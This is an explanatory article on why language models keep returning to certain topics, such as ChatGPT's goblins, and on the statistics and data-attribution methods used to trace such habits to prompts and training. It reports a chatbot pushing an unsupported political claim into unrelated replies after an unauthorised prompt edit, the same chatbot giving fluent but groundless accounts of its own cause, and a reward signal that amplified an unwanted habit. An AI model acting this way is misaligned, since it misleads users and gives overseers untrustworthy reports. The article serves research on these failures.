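# Why language models keep returning to the same topics, and how the habit is traced to training data

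## What is a recurring preference, and where could it come from?

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text by practising on an enormous amount of it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic then train the program further, until it answers questions and holds a conversation. Nobody writes its sentences in advance, and its makers regularly find habits they never asked for. ChatGPT began putting goblins into its metaphors, and *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives OpenAI's account of how that happened. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) found, in a sample of 20,000 stories, that four current models kept returning to lighthouses and to a character called Elias. One of Anthropic's Claude models kept bringing up the British cultural theorist Mark Fisher.

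A *recurring preference* is a topic, name, image or phrase that a model brings up unprompted much more often than a stated baseline would predict. The term describes frequency and implies nothing about feelings or wants. In this sense, a bent coin that lands heads seven times in ten has a preference for heads.

A bare count of how often a model mentions goblins is hard to interpret, because goblins are expected in a fantasy game but surprising in advice about databases. Interpreting the count requires a *baseline*, meaning the text or model against which to compare the rate of mention. The *overrepresentation* is the rate in the model's output divided by the rate in the baseline. If the name Elias appears in 20 of every 100 stories from a chatbot and in 1 of every 1,000 published stories, its overrepresentation is 200. Against a second chatbot with the same habit, it would be about 1, and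 the comparison would not reveal the habit.

### Four things that look alike

A *verbal tic* is a recurring preference for a word or phrase rather than a subject. An answer that calls a software bug a "little goblin" is still about software. Raising a topic unprompted is more intrusive because it changes what the answer is about, as when someone asks about baseball and gets a paragraph on South African politics. The name Elias falls between these cases. The user asked for a story but not for that name, so the name counts as unprompted.

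Naming a favourite when asked is different from returning to a topic unprompted. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", up to eight times each. For the tree request, 95% of the answers were "oak". When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. These results don't show whether the same models bring up oaks in conversations about other subjects. The favourite can also depend on how the question is asked. When asked for a painter, the models most often named Picasso if limited to one word, but most often began with van Gogh if they could answer at length.

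Experimenters can also have a model choose between tasks, such as writing a poem or repairing a spreadsheet. This ranks only the options they supplied, and a model could choose the poem every time without ever mentioning poetry unprompted. Such experiments bear on whether models have anything like wants, while counts of how often a model mentions goblins mostly don't, and confusing the two makes it easy to read too much into the counts.

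### From raw text to assistant

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example of how an assistant is made because its training is well documented. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025, *Olmo 3*) released the data for every stage, along with *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model saved at successive points in training. Commercial laboratories publish far less, but their training stages seem to follow broadly the same order.

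*Pretraining* is the first and by far the largest stage. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make the correct token more likely next time. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens this way. The model could pick up a habit at this stage because the text already contains it. If the keepers in a million lighthouse stories are lonely old men, the model will tend to write keepers as lonely old men.

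The simplest version of that idea, that a model repeats whatever was most common, does badly when tested. In Parikh's census, the winning answer was also the answer with the highest word frequency in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot" but got only 4 of 828 votes for a vegetable. If models drew answers in proportion to word frequency, the winner would get an average share of 12%, but the actual share was 63%. The test isn't conclusive, because the frequencies come from a general lexicon and not from any model's own training data. But *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) reports from a preliminary analysis that frequency in pretraining text doesn't predict the favourites on its own either.

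After pretraining, Ettinger and colleagues ran a shorter stage called midtraining on 100 billion tokens, deliberately including instructions and worked reasoning in the data. So a "base" model, one not yet turned into an assistant, may already have been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text, and it can acquire an assistant's habits at this stage.

*Post-training* covers the later stages that turn the text predictor into an assistant. It usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines as next-token training on pairs of prompts and responses. This trains the model to reproduce the example responses. Other models write many of those examples, so the model being trained could pick up habits from their writing.

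Fortier and colleagues tested how readily a preference passes from training data to a model, using the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on 950 general examples plus 30 that showed how to answer a request for a metaphor. None of those 30 covered the five test topics. The model still favoured one image for four of the five, such as a river for time. The researchers then added one ready-made metaphor per topic and fine-tuned the base model again. An added image that was already the favourite rose to between 48% and 92% of the answers, depending on the topic, while one that had ranked sixth reached 1% to 12%. The model did not adopt absurd images. After training on a metaphor that likened time to a sandwich, it still likened time to a river in 48 answers out of 100.

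Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can reveal and amplify a habit but cannot introduce one. Their own results don't support a claim that strong, since the model picked up the absurd metaphor once the data held five to seven copies of it. Seven copies in roughly a thousand examples is a lot, and real SFT collections can run to millions. The experiment doesn't show whether the number of copies matters or their share of the data. A tic that appears throughout a teacher model's answers might be common enough by either measure.

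*Preference data*, which usually come next, are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains on these pairs directly, making the chosen answers more likely relative to the rejected ones, without the separate scoring model used in older methods. A pair does not record why one answer was chosen. If the chosen story has a main character named Elias, training can make its plot, its prose and the name Elias more likely together. Hamilton and Mimno found that their lighthouse words were uncommon in pretraining data but present in preference data that all current models have probably used.

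In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, called *rollouts*. A *reward signal* gives each one a score, and training adjusts the model to score higher. The score may come from a second model that imitates human judgement or from a fixed rule, such as whether a sum is correct. If the scorer rates some flourish slightly higher, the model will learn to use it over many rollouts. OpenAI traced the goblins to a reward of this kind. A fixed rule doesn't score style, but phrases that happen to accompany right answers could still become more common.

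Companies also reuse rollouts as SFT examples or preference data. If a reward made a habit slightly more common in those rollouts, a model trained on them can learn to copy it, even if the reward is no longer used.

Where a model's answers lose diversity in post-training seems to depend more on the data than on the type of stage. Parikh compared checkpoints from three open training pipelines and found that SFT made the largest single step towards the answers everybody gives. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports a more mixed result from two branches of Olmo 3, which go through the same three kinds of post-training on different data. The Think branch, which reasons at length before it answers, lost 62% of the base model's diversity at SFT. The Instruct branch, which answers directly, had lost only 38% by that point, and its diversity collapsed at DPO. The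 comparison is imperfect because Instruct starts from Think's SFT checkpoint. Lost diversity is also not quite the same as a recurring preference, although answers that narrow must narrow to something. Still, checking only SFT, or only DPO, for the source of a preference will sometimes miss it.

### Why the system prompt comes first

A habit can come from the *system prompt* instead of training. This is text that the company places before every conversation, often hidden from the user, to tell the model how to behave. It may assign a *persona*, the character a model plays when it answers, although training can instil one too. One line in a system prompt can start a fixation immediately without changing the weights, and deleting the line can end it. Anyone who doesn't check the prompt risks searching trillions of training tokens for the source of a habit that one sentence in the prompt caused.

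The best-known example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. On 14 May 2025 it began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that no credible evidence supports. *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus...* (Associated Press, 2025) describes such replies to posts about video games, baseball and the return of the HBO name. When the computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent Grok a photo from a dog show and asked "is this true?", it replied with a paragraph about attacks on white farmers.

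xAI answered the next day with a statement, whose text appears in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. At about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt on X, one that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

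If xAI's statement is accurate, the behaviour was caused by the prompt, not by any stage of training. But xAI did not name the employee, quote the added text, or report any experiment in which restoring the text brought the behaviour back. It also did not explain why an instruction about one political topic would make that topic appear in replies to posts about baseball.

The circumstances favour xAI's account. The replies started and stopped within about a day, and Golbeck noticed that they made nearly identical points, whereas chatbot output normally varies. In February, xAI had blamed an employee's prompt edit for an episode in which Grok avoided naming Musk and Donald Trump as spreaders of misinformation. But a bad fine-tuning update that was quickly rolled back might have looked much the same to outsiders, so the attribution still depends heavily on the company's word.

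Asking Grok did not reveal the cause. *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) reports a response in which Grok gave the cause as an instruction from its makers. The response in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Can't Stop Talking About 'White Genocide'* (Mediaite, 2025) was a technical-sounding story about a fine-tuning update that had given the topic too much weight. A model can sometimes repeat its prompt, but it has no record of its own training, and it will generate a fluent explanation whether or not it has access to the cause.

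A worse incident two months later was better explained. After Grok posted antisemitic remarks in July 2025, its account on X published a statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces. The statement describes "multiple ablations", that is, removing parts of the instructions to see what changes, and attributes the remarks to three lines. This kind of evidence was missing in May. However, one of the three lines appears nowhere in the prompt history that xAI had published, as Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, so the published prompt can differ from the one in use.

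Many system prompts were not public. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed none for their frontier systems as of July 2025. When a model's weights are public, the best check is to run it without the company's software. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that users saw DeepSeek's R1 refuse to criticise the Chinese ruling party, and that the refusals disappeared when people ran the weights independently. For closed models, the closest alternative is to send each question through the API in a fresh conversation with no system prompt, as Parikh did. Search results can also influence a model's answers. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that in July 2025 Grok 4 was looking up Musk's views before it answered.

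A prompt can also hide a model's habit. OpenAI added an instruction not to mention goblins to the prompt for Codex, its coding agent, because the underlying model still tended to bring them up. A Codex transcript without goblins is therefore weak evidence that the habit is absent from the weights.

A recurring preference can also come from researchers changing a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. This cause is rare outside laboratories but needs ruling out. In 2024 Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, which worked the Golden Gate Bridge into love stories and advice on how to spend ten dollars. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* contrasts it with Grok, because Anthropic had found the part of the model's activations that corresponded to the bridge and amplified it. Researchers can also read activations without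 changing them, using a *probe*, a direction in activation space that measures how strongly a concept or behaviour is present.

### What it means to trace a habit to data

If the habit persists with no system prompt and no tampering, it comes from training. The next step is *data attribution*, which means estimating which training examples caused a given output or behaviour. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that the answer depends on what one holds fixed. Examples that come late in training have more influence than early ones, so asking how each example affected the model from this particular run is different from asking what would happen if one reshuffled the data and trained again.

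People who say they have traced a habit may have found where similar text occurs in the data, which examples changed the behaviour, or why the model generalised from those examples as it did. A search engine can find similar text, so it is tempting to stop there.

Searching the fine-tuning data for a model's recurring topic can miss the examples that caused it. In the metaphor experiments, a search for metaphors about time would have found the sandwich metaphor, which had no visible effect. It would not have found a river metaphor, even though the model compared time to a river. In the first round of training, a set of 30 metaphors about other things had led the model to make that comparison.

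The most direct way to find out which examples changed the behaviour is a *retraining test*, in which researchers remove or change the suspected data, train again, and measure whether the behaviour changes. Fortier and colleagues could do this repeatedly because they had a small model and about a thousand examples. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the full training process for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days on 1,024 processors and cost about $2.75 million. Post-training took only about nine of those days, so testing suspected examples in the SFT data is much cheaper than testing those in the pretraining data. For most suspected data, researchers have to estimate the effect without retraining.

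Even a successful retraining test doesn't explain why a preference generalises. OpenAI applied the reward that favoured goblins under a single persona, but mentions of goblins spread to answers without that persona, and identifying the reward doesn't explain why. Biderman and colleagues similarly distinguish asking why a model gave a certain output from asking "why did the model develop this behavior?" Nobody has yet answered the second question for the river preference. Fortier and colleagues show that this preference existed before fine-tuning and that word frequency alone doesn't predict it, but they leave identifying the factors that would predict it to future work.

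## How do you show that a model mentions something too often?

Most suspicions that a model has a habit start with an anecdote, so researchers need to confirm the habit exists before looking for its cause. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" 52%.

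The researcher was right, but a few sightings couldn't have proved it. People remember a goblin in an answer about databases and forget the hundreds of answers without one. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 28 public discussions and personal reviews of chatbots' writing but didn't estimate a rate from them, because nobody knows how many unremarkable answers the writers had also read. Complaints in the same thread also aren't independent observations.

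### Counting the mentions

To test whether a model mentions a topic too often, researchers write prompts that leave the subject open, collect many answers, and calculate the share that mention the topic. They then divide that share by the share in a baseline.

A request for a fairy tale invites goblins, so we would learn little about the model from such prompts. To avoid suggesting a topic as far as possible, Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, wrote 36 openings with no names or subject matter, such as "Actually," and "Let's break this down.", including six that were only punctuation. They also left out the chat template, the hidden markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. With the template, models often replied by asking what the user wanted. Without it, they continued writing about whatever came up.

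People don't use chatbots that way, though. To learn how often users would see a habit, it's better to give the model real questions unrelated to the suspected topic.

Small changes in wording can greatly change a model's answers. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, asked 45 models to endorse everyday choices, such as naming a cat Luna. How often they agreed differed by 25 percentage points on average between questions ending in "maybe?" and those ending in "right?" A habit that shows up under only one wording may be a reaction to that wording, so a hundred answers to each of a hundred prompts usually give better evidence than ten thousand answers to one prompt.

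Researchers also have to decide what counts as a mention. Plurals and close synonyms should be included. OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were tics too, so counting only goblins would have missed part of the habit. Most uses of "frog", however, were legitimate. Wu and colleagues suggest reporting both the share of answers that contain the pattern and the share in which a reader judges it out of place.

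Both figures count answers, not individual mentions. A single story about a goblin may use the word forty times, and counting every mention would treat it as forty pieces of evidence. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) counts documents for this reason. A long answer is still more likely to include any given word. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) controls for length by checking a 12-token window in each text, whether a person or a model wrote it.

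### Choosing a baseline

Each baseline answers a different question.

| Baseline | What a ratio well above 1 suggests |
|---|---|
| Human writing of the same kind | The model brings the topic up more than people do |
| The pretrained model | Post-training added the habit or strengthened it |
| An earlier checkpoint or release | The habit grew between the two versions |
| Rival models | The habit is peculiar to this model, or stronger in it |
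| The same model under another prompt | Something in the prompt brings the habit out |

Comparing a model's writing with human text gives the largest ratios. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, write 2,000 pieces of fiction, and found the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as in human text. People hardly ever write "Elara", so a few more uses in the human text would greatly lower that ratio. The single-word comparison also measured the model's stories against general word frequencies. Some of the excess of "stammered" (2,043 times the human rate) is therefore probably due to genre, because characters in novels stammer more than people in the news. For three-word phrases, Paech and colleagues used human creative writing and books from Project Gutenberg, which are a fairer match. The top phrase, "heart hammered ribs" (with small words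 removed), still appeared at 1,192 times the human rate.

Juzek and Ward (2025) used the pretrained model as the baseline in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They had the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's continuations and 51.4 times in the assistant's. The assistant used 814 words significantly more than the base model did. It also used 813 of these more than the real second halves did, so the increase didn't simply bring the model in line with how scientists write. Because the comparison covers all of post-training at once, it can't show which stage was responsible.

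Their top twenty also includes "theanine", a compound found in tea, at 10.7 occurrences per million words. That is some 24 occurrences in about 2.2 million words, and a few abstracts about theanine could have supplied all of them, because the study counted words instead of answers. The base model's rate of 0.6 per million amounts to one or two occurrences.

Comparing a model with an earlier release helps show when a habit began, which narrows the search for its cause. OpenAI's 175% figure comes from such a comparison, but it is based on live ChatGPT traffic, where the users can change as well as the model. If a release attracts more people who play fantasy games, mentions of goblins will rise even if the model is no more likely than before to bring them up. Mentions will also rise if a joke about goblins spreads and people start asking about them.

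Sending both versions the same fixed set of prompts avoids this problem, as long as each version's name still refers to the same model. Wu and colleagues report that on 25 September 2026 Xiaomi replaced the model behind its MiMo-V2.6-Pro service without changing the name. Parikh adds that published prompts can end up in training data, so a fixed set needs new prompts as well.

Comparing a chatbot with rival models is a good way to find what sets it apart, but it tends to miss habits they all share, such as answering "serendipity" when asked for a word.

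The remaining comparison keeps the model the same and changes the prompt. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this with AI agents that look for unexpected behaviour in real transcripts, edit the prompt and see whether the behaviour changes. They also tested whether tools that read a model's activations helped other agents predict the effects of these edits. Agents with the tools did no better than those that only read the transcript.

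### How certain is the ratio?

Suppose a model mentions goblins in 30 of 10,000 answers and the baseline model mentions them in 6 of 10,000. The overrepresentation is the ratio of the two, which is 5. Another 10,000 answers from each model would give somewhat different counts, so we also need to estimate how far the true ratio could plausibly be from 5.

The usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio, because on that scale a doubling and a halving are equally far from no difference. For rare mentions, the standard error of the log ratio is roughly the square root of one over each count added together:

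√(1/30 + 1/6) ≈ 0.447

The natural logarithm of 5 is 1.609. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval from 0.733 to 2.486, which converts back to ratios from about 2.1 to 12. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere in that range.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the baseline's 6 mentions. Collecting ten times as many answers from the first model, and finding 300 mentions in 100,000, would only narrow the interval to between 2.2 and 11.2. Collecting ten times as many from the baseline instead, and finding 60 in 100,000, would narrow it to between 3.2 and 7.8. The model with fewer mentions needs more data, though people are tempted to sample the one they suspect.

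If the baseline contains no goblins, the ratio is infinite. A common fix is to add a small number to both counts. With 30 mentions against none, adding 0.5 gives a ratio of 61 and adding 0.1 gives 301, so the ratio depends almost entirely on an arbitrary choice. A ratio like Elara's should come with the raw counts.

The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. Suppose the 10,000 answers are 100 answers to each of 100 prompts, and all 30 goblins come from one prompt about caves. The calculation would give the same interval, although the evidence comes from a single prompt. Wu and colleagues recommend resampling whole tasks, which here means repeatedly drawing a random set of prompts, recalculating the ratio each time and seeing how much it varies.

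### Searching through 50,000 words

So far the researcher has picked goblins in advance. Often nobody knows what the habit is, so the natural approach is to compare every word in the vocabulary and look at the most extreme differences.

If the two models do not differ in how often they use any of 50,000 words, testing each word at the 5% level will still flag about 2,500. The goblin result above is much stronger, at 3.6 standard errors from no difference. Luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 3 times in 10,000 (this probability is the *p-value*). That is convincing for a word chosen in advance, but if we tested 50,000 words with no real difference, about 16 would have results at least as extreme.

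The strictest correction, named after the mathematician Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each word then needs a p-value of one in a million or lower, and the result for goblins doesn't meet that threshold. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it also misses many real habits.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction allows some false alarms but should keep them, on average, to at most about 5% of the accepted words. It ranks the words by p-value, from smallest to largest, finds the last one whose p-value is no more than 5% times its rank divided by 50,000, and accepts that word and every word ranked above it. The goblins would pass if about 320 words had results at least as strong, because that many strong results are hard to explain by luck.

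The simplest safeguard is to find a suspicious word in one set of answers and test it on a new set. If researchers test only that word, the ordinary 5% threshold needs no adjustment.

Ranking the words is a separate problem, which corrections don't solve. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) demonstrated it with US Senate speeches about abortion. When one party's rate was subtracted from the other's, "to" dominated the Democratic list and "the" dominated the Republican one, because tiny relative differences in very common words are large in absolute terms. Ratios had the opposite fault and favored rare words. The odds of a Republican using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, which makes sense in a debate about abortion, but the figure for "April" was even higher, at 7.4.

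Their remedy compares the odds of a word in two collections of text, after adding a small prior count to both:

δ = log[(y₁ + α) / (n₁ + α₀ − y₁ − α)] − log[(y₂ + α) / (n₂ + α₀ − y₂ − α)]

Here y is the number of times the word occurs in a collection, n is the total number of words in that collection, α is the word's prior count, and α₀ is the sum of the prior counts over the whole vocabulary. Dividing δ by its standard error, approximately √(1/(y₁ + α) + 1/(y₂ + α)), gives the z-score used to rank the words.

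Suppose, again with invented counts, that two collections are the same size and α is 0.5. One word occurs 4 times in the first collection and never in the second, a ratio of 9 after the adjustment. Another occurs 300 times in the first and 150 times in the second, a ratio of about 2. The z-scores are about 1.5 and 6.9, so the second word ranks far higher.

The prior can also reflect ordinary usage. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) uses 10,000 real chat prompts as a background collection and gives a larger α to words that are common there. This adds a great many imaginary occurrences of "the" to both sides, which pulls its ratio towards 1.

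None of this helps with repeated mentions, since "theanine" would still get a z-score a little above 3. A partial defence is to check whether a word stands out in two separate sets of tasks. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) calculates a z-score for each set and ranks words by the lower of their two scores, so a word that is prominent in only one set ranks lower.

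### Finding habits nobody has named

Word lists are a poor way to find a recurring subject, because a model could write about the Bible constantly without any single verse standing out. Kwon and Zou instead had a language model label the topic of each of 256,000 texts from 16 models. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1% of their texts and mathematics in 24.6%. Llama models leaned towards literature, and Qwen models often produced multiple-choice questions. DeepSeek models wrote about religion in 4.6% of their texts, compared with less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS.

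The labels came from GPT-OSS-120B, which belongs to one of the model families being tested, but the main results were similar with other labellers. How often a model writes about a topic is a poor guide to its ability in that topic. GPT-OSS wrote about law less than 0.2% of the time, but Kwon and Zou note that it isn't necessarily worse than the others on legal benchmarks.

Another approach is to train a classifier, a program that predicts which model wrote a text. If it does better than chance on texts it hasn't seen, the models must differ. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues collected 11,000 answers from each of five chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3). They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per chatbot and tested it on the rest. It identified the right chatbot 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for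 random guessing.

The result holds across different sets of prompts. In a similar test with four smaller models, classifiers trained on answers to one collection of prompts scored between 88% and 99% on others. Sun and colleagues also tried to separate answers that one model had produced under different sampling settings, but accuracy was barely above chance. Four sizes of Qwen 2.5, which share much of their training, were harder to tell apart than models from rival families. Accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing.

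They then damaged the texts in various ways and trained new classifiers to see what information remained:

| What the classifier received | Accuracy, five chatbots |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Formatting only, with the words blanked out | 73.1% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation or formatting | 88.9% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Answers paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
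| Answers translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Answers summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

A much simpler classifier, which used only weighted counts of words and two-word phrases, reached 85.5%. The phrases that helped it most were ordinary ones, such as "certainly" and "overall" for ChatGPT and "according to" and "based on" for Claude.

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* concludes from the paraphrases and translations that meaning matters more than exact wording, but the experiments don't quite establish that. A paraphrase changes "certainly" but can keep the order of the points, the amount of detail and the layout, none of which is exactly meaning. Shuffled words also still reveal what an answer was about. The summaries are better evidence because they remove most of the layout and detail, and accuracy on them, at 58.1%, is still nearly three times chance. The models evidently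 differ in what they include as well as in how they phrase it, so a search limited to favourite words would miss some of the differences.

High accuracy is weak evidence of any particular habit, however. A classifier can score well by using only the word "certainly" and ignoring mentions of goblins. If goblins appear in 30 of 10,000 answers, recognising them can improve accuracy on that model's answers by at most 0.3 percentage points.

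The same study offers direct evidence that habits pass from one model to another through training data. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen 2.5 7B, a base model, on answers from Llama and another copy on answers from Gemma. A classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. When they fine-tuned Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy at telling those two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Two chatbots may therefore share a habit because both learned it from a third, which is another reason to be careful about using rival models as a baseline.

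Unlike a classifier, several methods from 2026 describe the differences between models in plain language. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. A language model listed the differences between the two answers to each prompt, software grouped similar differences, and a language model summed up each group in a sentence. For two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the method showed that the preview version used more tables than the stable one. An ordinary text search confirmed this, finding tables in 13.9% of the preview version's answers and 0.7% of the stable version's.

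The method failed on a version of Gemma that other researchers had trained to assume that the user was a woman. Few of the 1,000 prompts could have revealed that assumption, and it never appeared in the answers. Topic-neutral prompts keep researchers from introducing a topic themselves, but they can miss a habit that appears only in particular settings.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) builds safeguards against false alarms into the search for differences between models. One language model proposes a difference after reading about 20 pairs of answers. A second scores how well an answer to a new prompt fits the proposal, without being told which model wrote the answer. Pope and colleagues then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to the results.

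The method was tested on a model given 36 different personas, one at a time, through system prompts. In every run, at least one group of prompts unrelated to the persona led to a correct description of it, and on average 65% of the groups did. This doesn't show that the method would have found the goblins, because a persona that affects every answer is far easier to detect than a word that appears in three answers per thousand.

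For rare habits, it may help to look at the probabilities a model gives to words. The probability of "goblin" can rise after fine-tuning even if the word never appears in a transcript. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares these probabilities before and after fine-tuning, and reports that they can reveal a change even on text unrelated to the new behaviour. Goodfire, an interpretability company, exaggerates the change. At each step, it takes the difference between the new and old models' scores for every possible next token, multiplies it by a chosen factor and adds it to the new model's scores. Behaviour that would take a huge number of ordinary samples to find can then appear in a small number.

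Methods that examine a model's internals can also produce false alarms. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a feature that seems to exist only in the fine-tuned model may also be present in the original, or may have no effect on what the fine-tuned model writes. A model that mentions a goblin in one in ten exaggerated answers might mention one in only one in a million ordinary answers. Measuring the real rate still requires ordinary answers and a baseline.

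## Why did ChatGPT start talking about goblins?

By November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen 175%, which OpenAI did not find especially alarming. A few months later GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase, and this time users noticed too. In March 2026, a user called pants2 posted *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. One reply pointed out that engineers already talk about "gremlins in the machine", and suggested that models tend to use such metaphors because they express a complicated idea in one word. That could explain why ChatGPT mentioned goblins at all, but not why one release would mention them far more than the last, so OpenAI began a second investigation.

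### Two-thirds of the goblins came from one personality

ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the chatbot, such as Friendly, Cynical or Nerdy. In the system prompt for Nerdy, OpenAI described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and told the model to undercut pretension with playful language. OpenAI found that Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

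Nerdy's share of the goblins was therefore 66.7 / 2.5, or about 26.7, times its share of the responses. This compares Nerdy with an average that includes Nerdy, which makes the difference look smaller than it is. The other 97.5% of responses contained 33.3% of the mentions, so the ratio between the two rates is:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses. If OpenAI counted every use of the word "goblin", some of that gap may come from responses that repeat it.

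OpenAI argues that if goblins were just a general internet trend, they would have spread more evenly. That seems right, but the concentration has other possible explanations. People who want a nerdy chatbot may talk about fantasy games more often, and a model told to be playful may mention goblins without any special training. OpenAI accepts that the prompt explained part of the quirkiness.

Comparing each personality across releases helps separate these explanations. OpenAI charted the changes between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* describes most of the chart, and the newsletter Learn AI Repeat gives the figures for the Friendly and default personalities.

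| Personality | Change in "goblin" mentions | New rate divided by old rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881.4% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737.3% | 8.4 |
| Cynical | +452.9% | 5.5 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Professional, Efficient | Little change or a slight fall | About 1 |

If the Nerdy prompt stayed the same, it can't explain a fortyfold rise on its own. If the 78-fold gap describes GPT-5.4, and the rest of ChatGPT changed about as much as the default personality did, then Nerdy responses under GPT-5.2 would have mentioned goblins only about 3 times as often as the others (78 × 1.64 / 39.8). Most of the gap would have opened within a few months, so a gradual change in who chose Nerdy is unlikely to be the cause.

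The chart doesn't show how often ChatGPT mentioned goblins, because OpenAI published no absolute rates. A fortyfold rise could take the word from 1 in 100,000 answers to 40 in 100,000, which few users would ever see, or from 1 in 1,000 to 40 in 1,000.

### The reward behind the habit

OpenAI suspected that something in its personality training was amplifying the habit. Its researchers used Codex to compare rollouts containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task containing neither word. Keeping the task the same matters because tasks that lead to mentions of goblins may also earn higher scores for unrelated reasons. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately. In 76.2% of the datasets, it tended to give higher scores to the rollouts that mentioned the creatures.

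An unbiased reward would favour the creatures in about half the datasets, so the strength of this evidence depends on how many datasets there were. OpenAI doesn't give the number. The smallest number that can produce 76.2% is 21, with the reward favouring creatures in 16 of them, and coin flips would do at least that well about 1 time in 75. With 32 out of 42, the chance falls to about 1 in 2,000. OpenAI also seems to have looked at several rewards and picked out the most striking, which weakens the evidence, though it suspected the personality training before it looked.

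The percentage also doesn't show how much higher the scores were. Even a tiny advantage could make goblins much more common over many training steps. If each step raised the odds of a goblin mention by 2% (an invented figure), 186 steps would raise them about fortyfold.

The audit doesn't quite show that the reward favoured goblins themselves. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and OpenAI had built this reward to encourage playfulness. Training would make goblins more common either way, but the difference matters more for the fix. A reward that favours whimsical metaphors in general would still promote other creatures after the goblins were removed, perhaps the raccoons or pigeons that had also become tics. One could check by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in the same rollouts and scoring them again, but OpenAI reports no such test.

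*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* (2026) quotes several guesses that outsiders made about the cause before OpenAI published its answer. The blogger Scott Alexander thought that a few human raters had loved goblin imagery and that training had overemphasised their feedback. Andy Ayrey suspected heavy training on programming problems, since good engineers often call strange bugs "cursed". Alexander came close, although OpenAI blames a reward for a particular personality and doesn't mention raters who liked goblins. The programming theory fits less well, because such training would probably have increased mentions of goblins in the Professional and Efficient personalities too.

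Christoph Riedl, a professor of information systems and network science at Northeastern University, told Northeastern Global News that the cause was probably feedback from people on the quality of answers. That isn't quite what OpenAI describes either. But Riedl also said that OpenAI may have had a rich idea of what "nerdy" means, while the model optimised for a very narrow version that happened to score highly, and this fits the audit well.

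### How the goblins spread to other personalities

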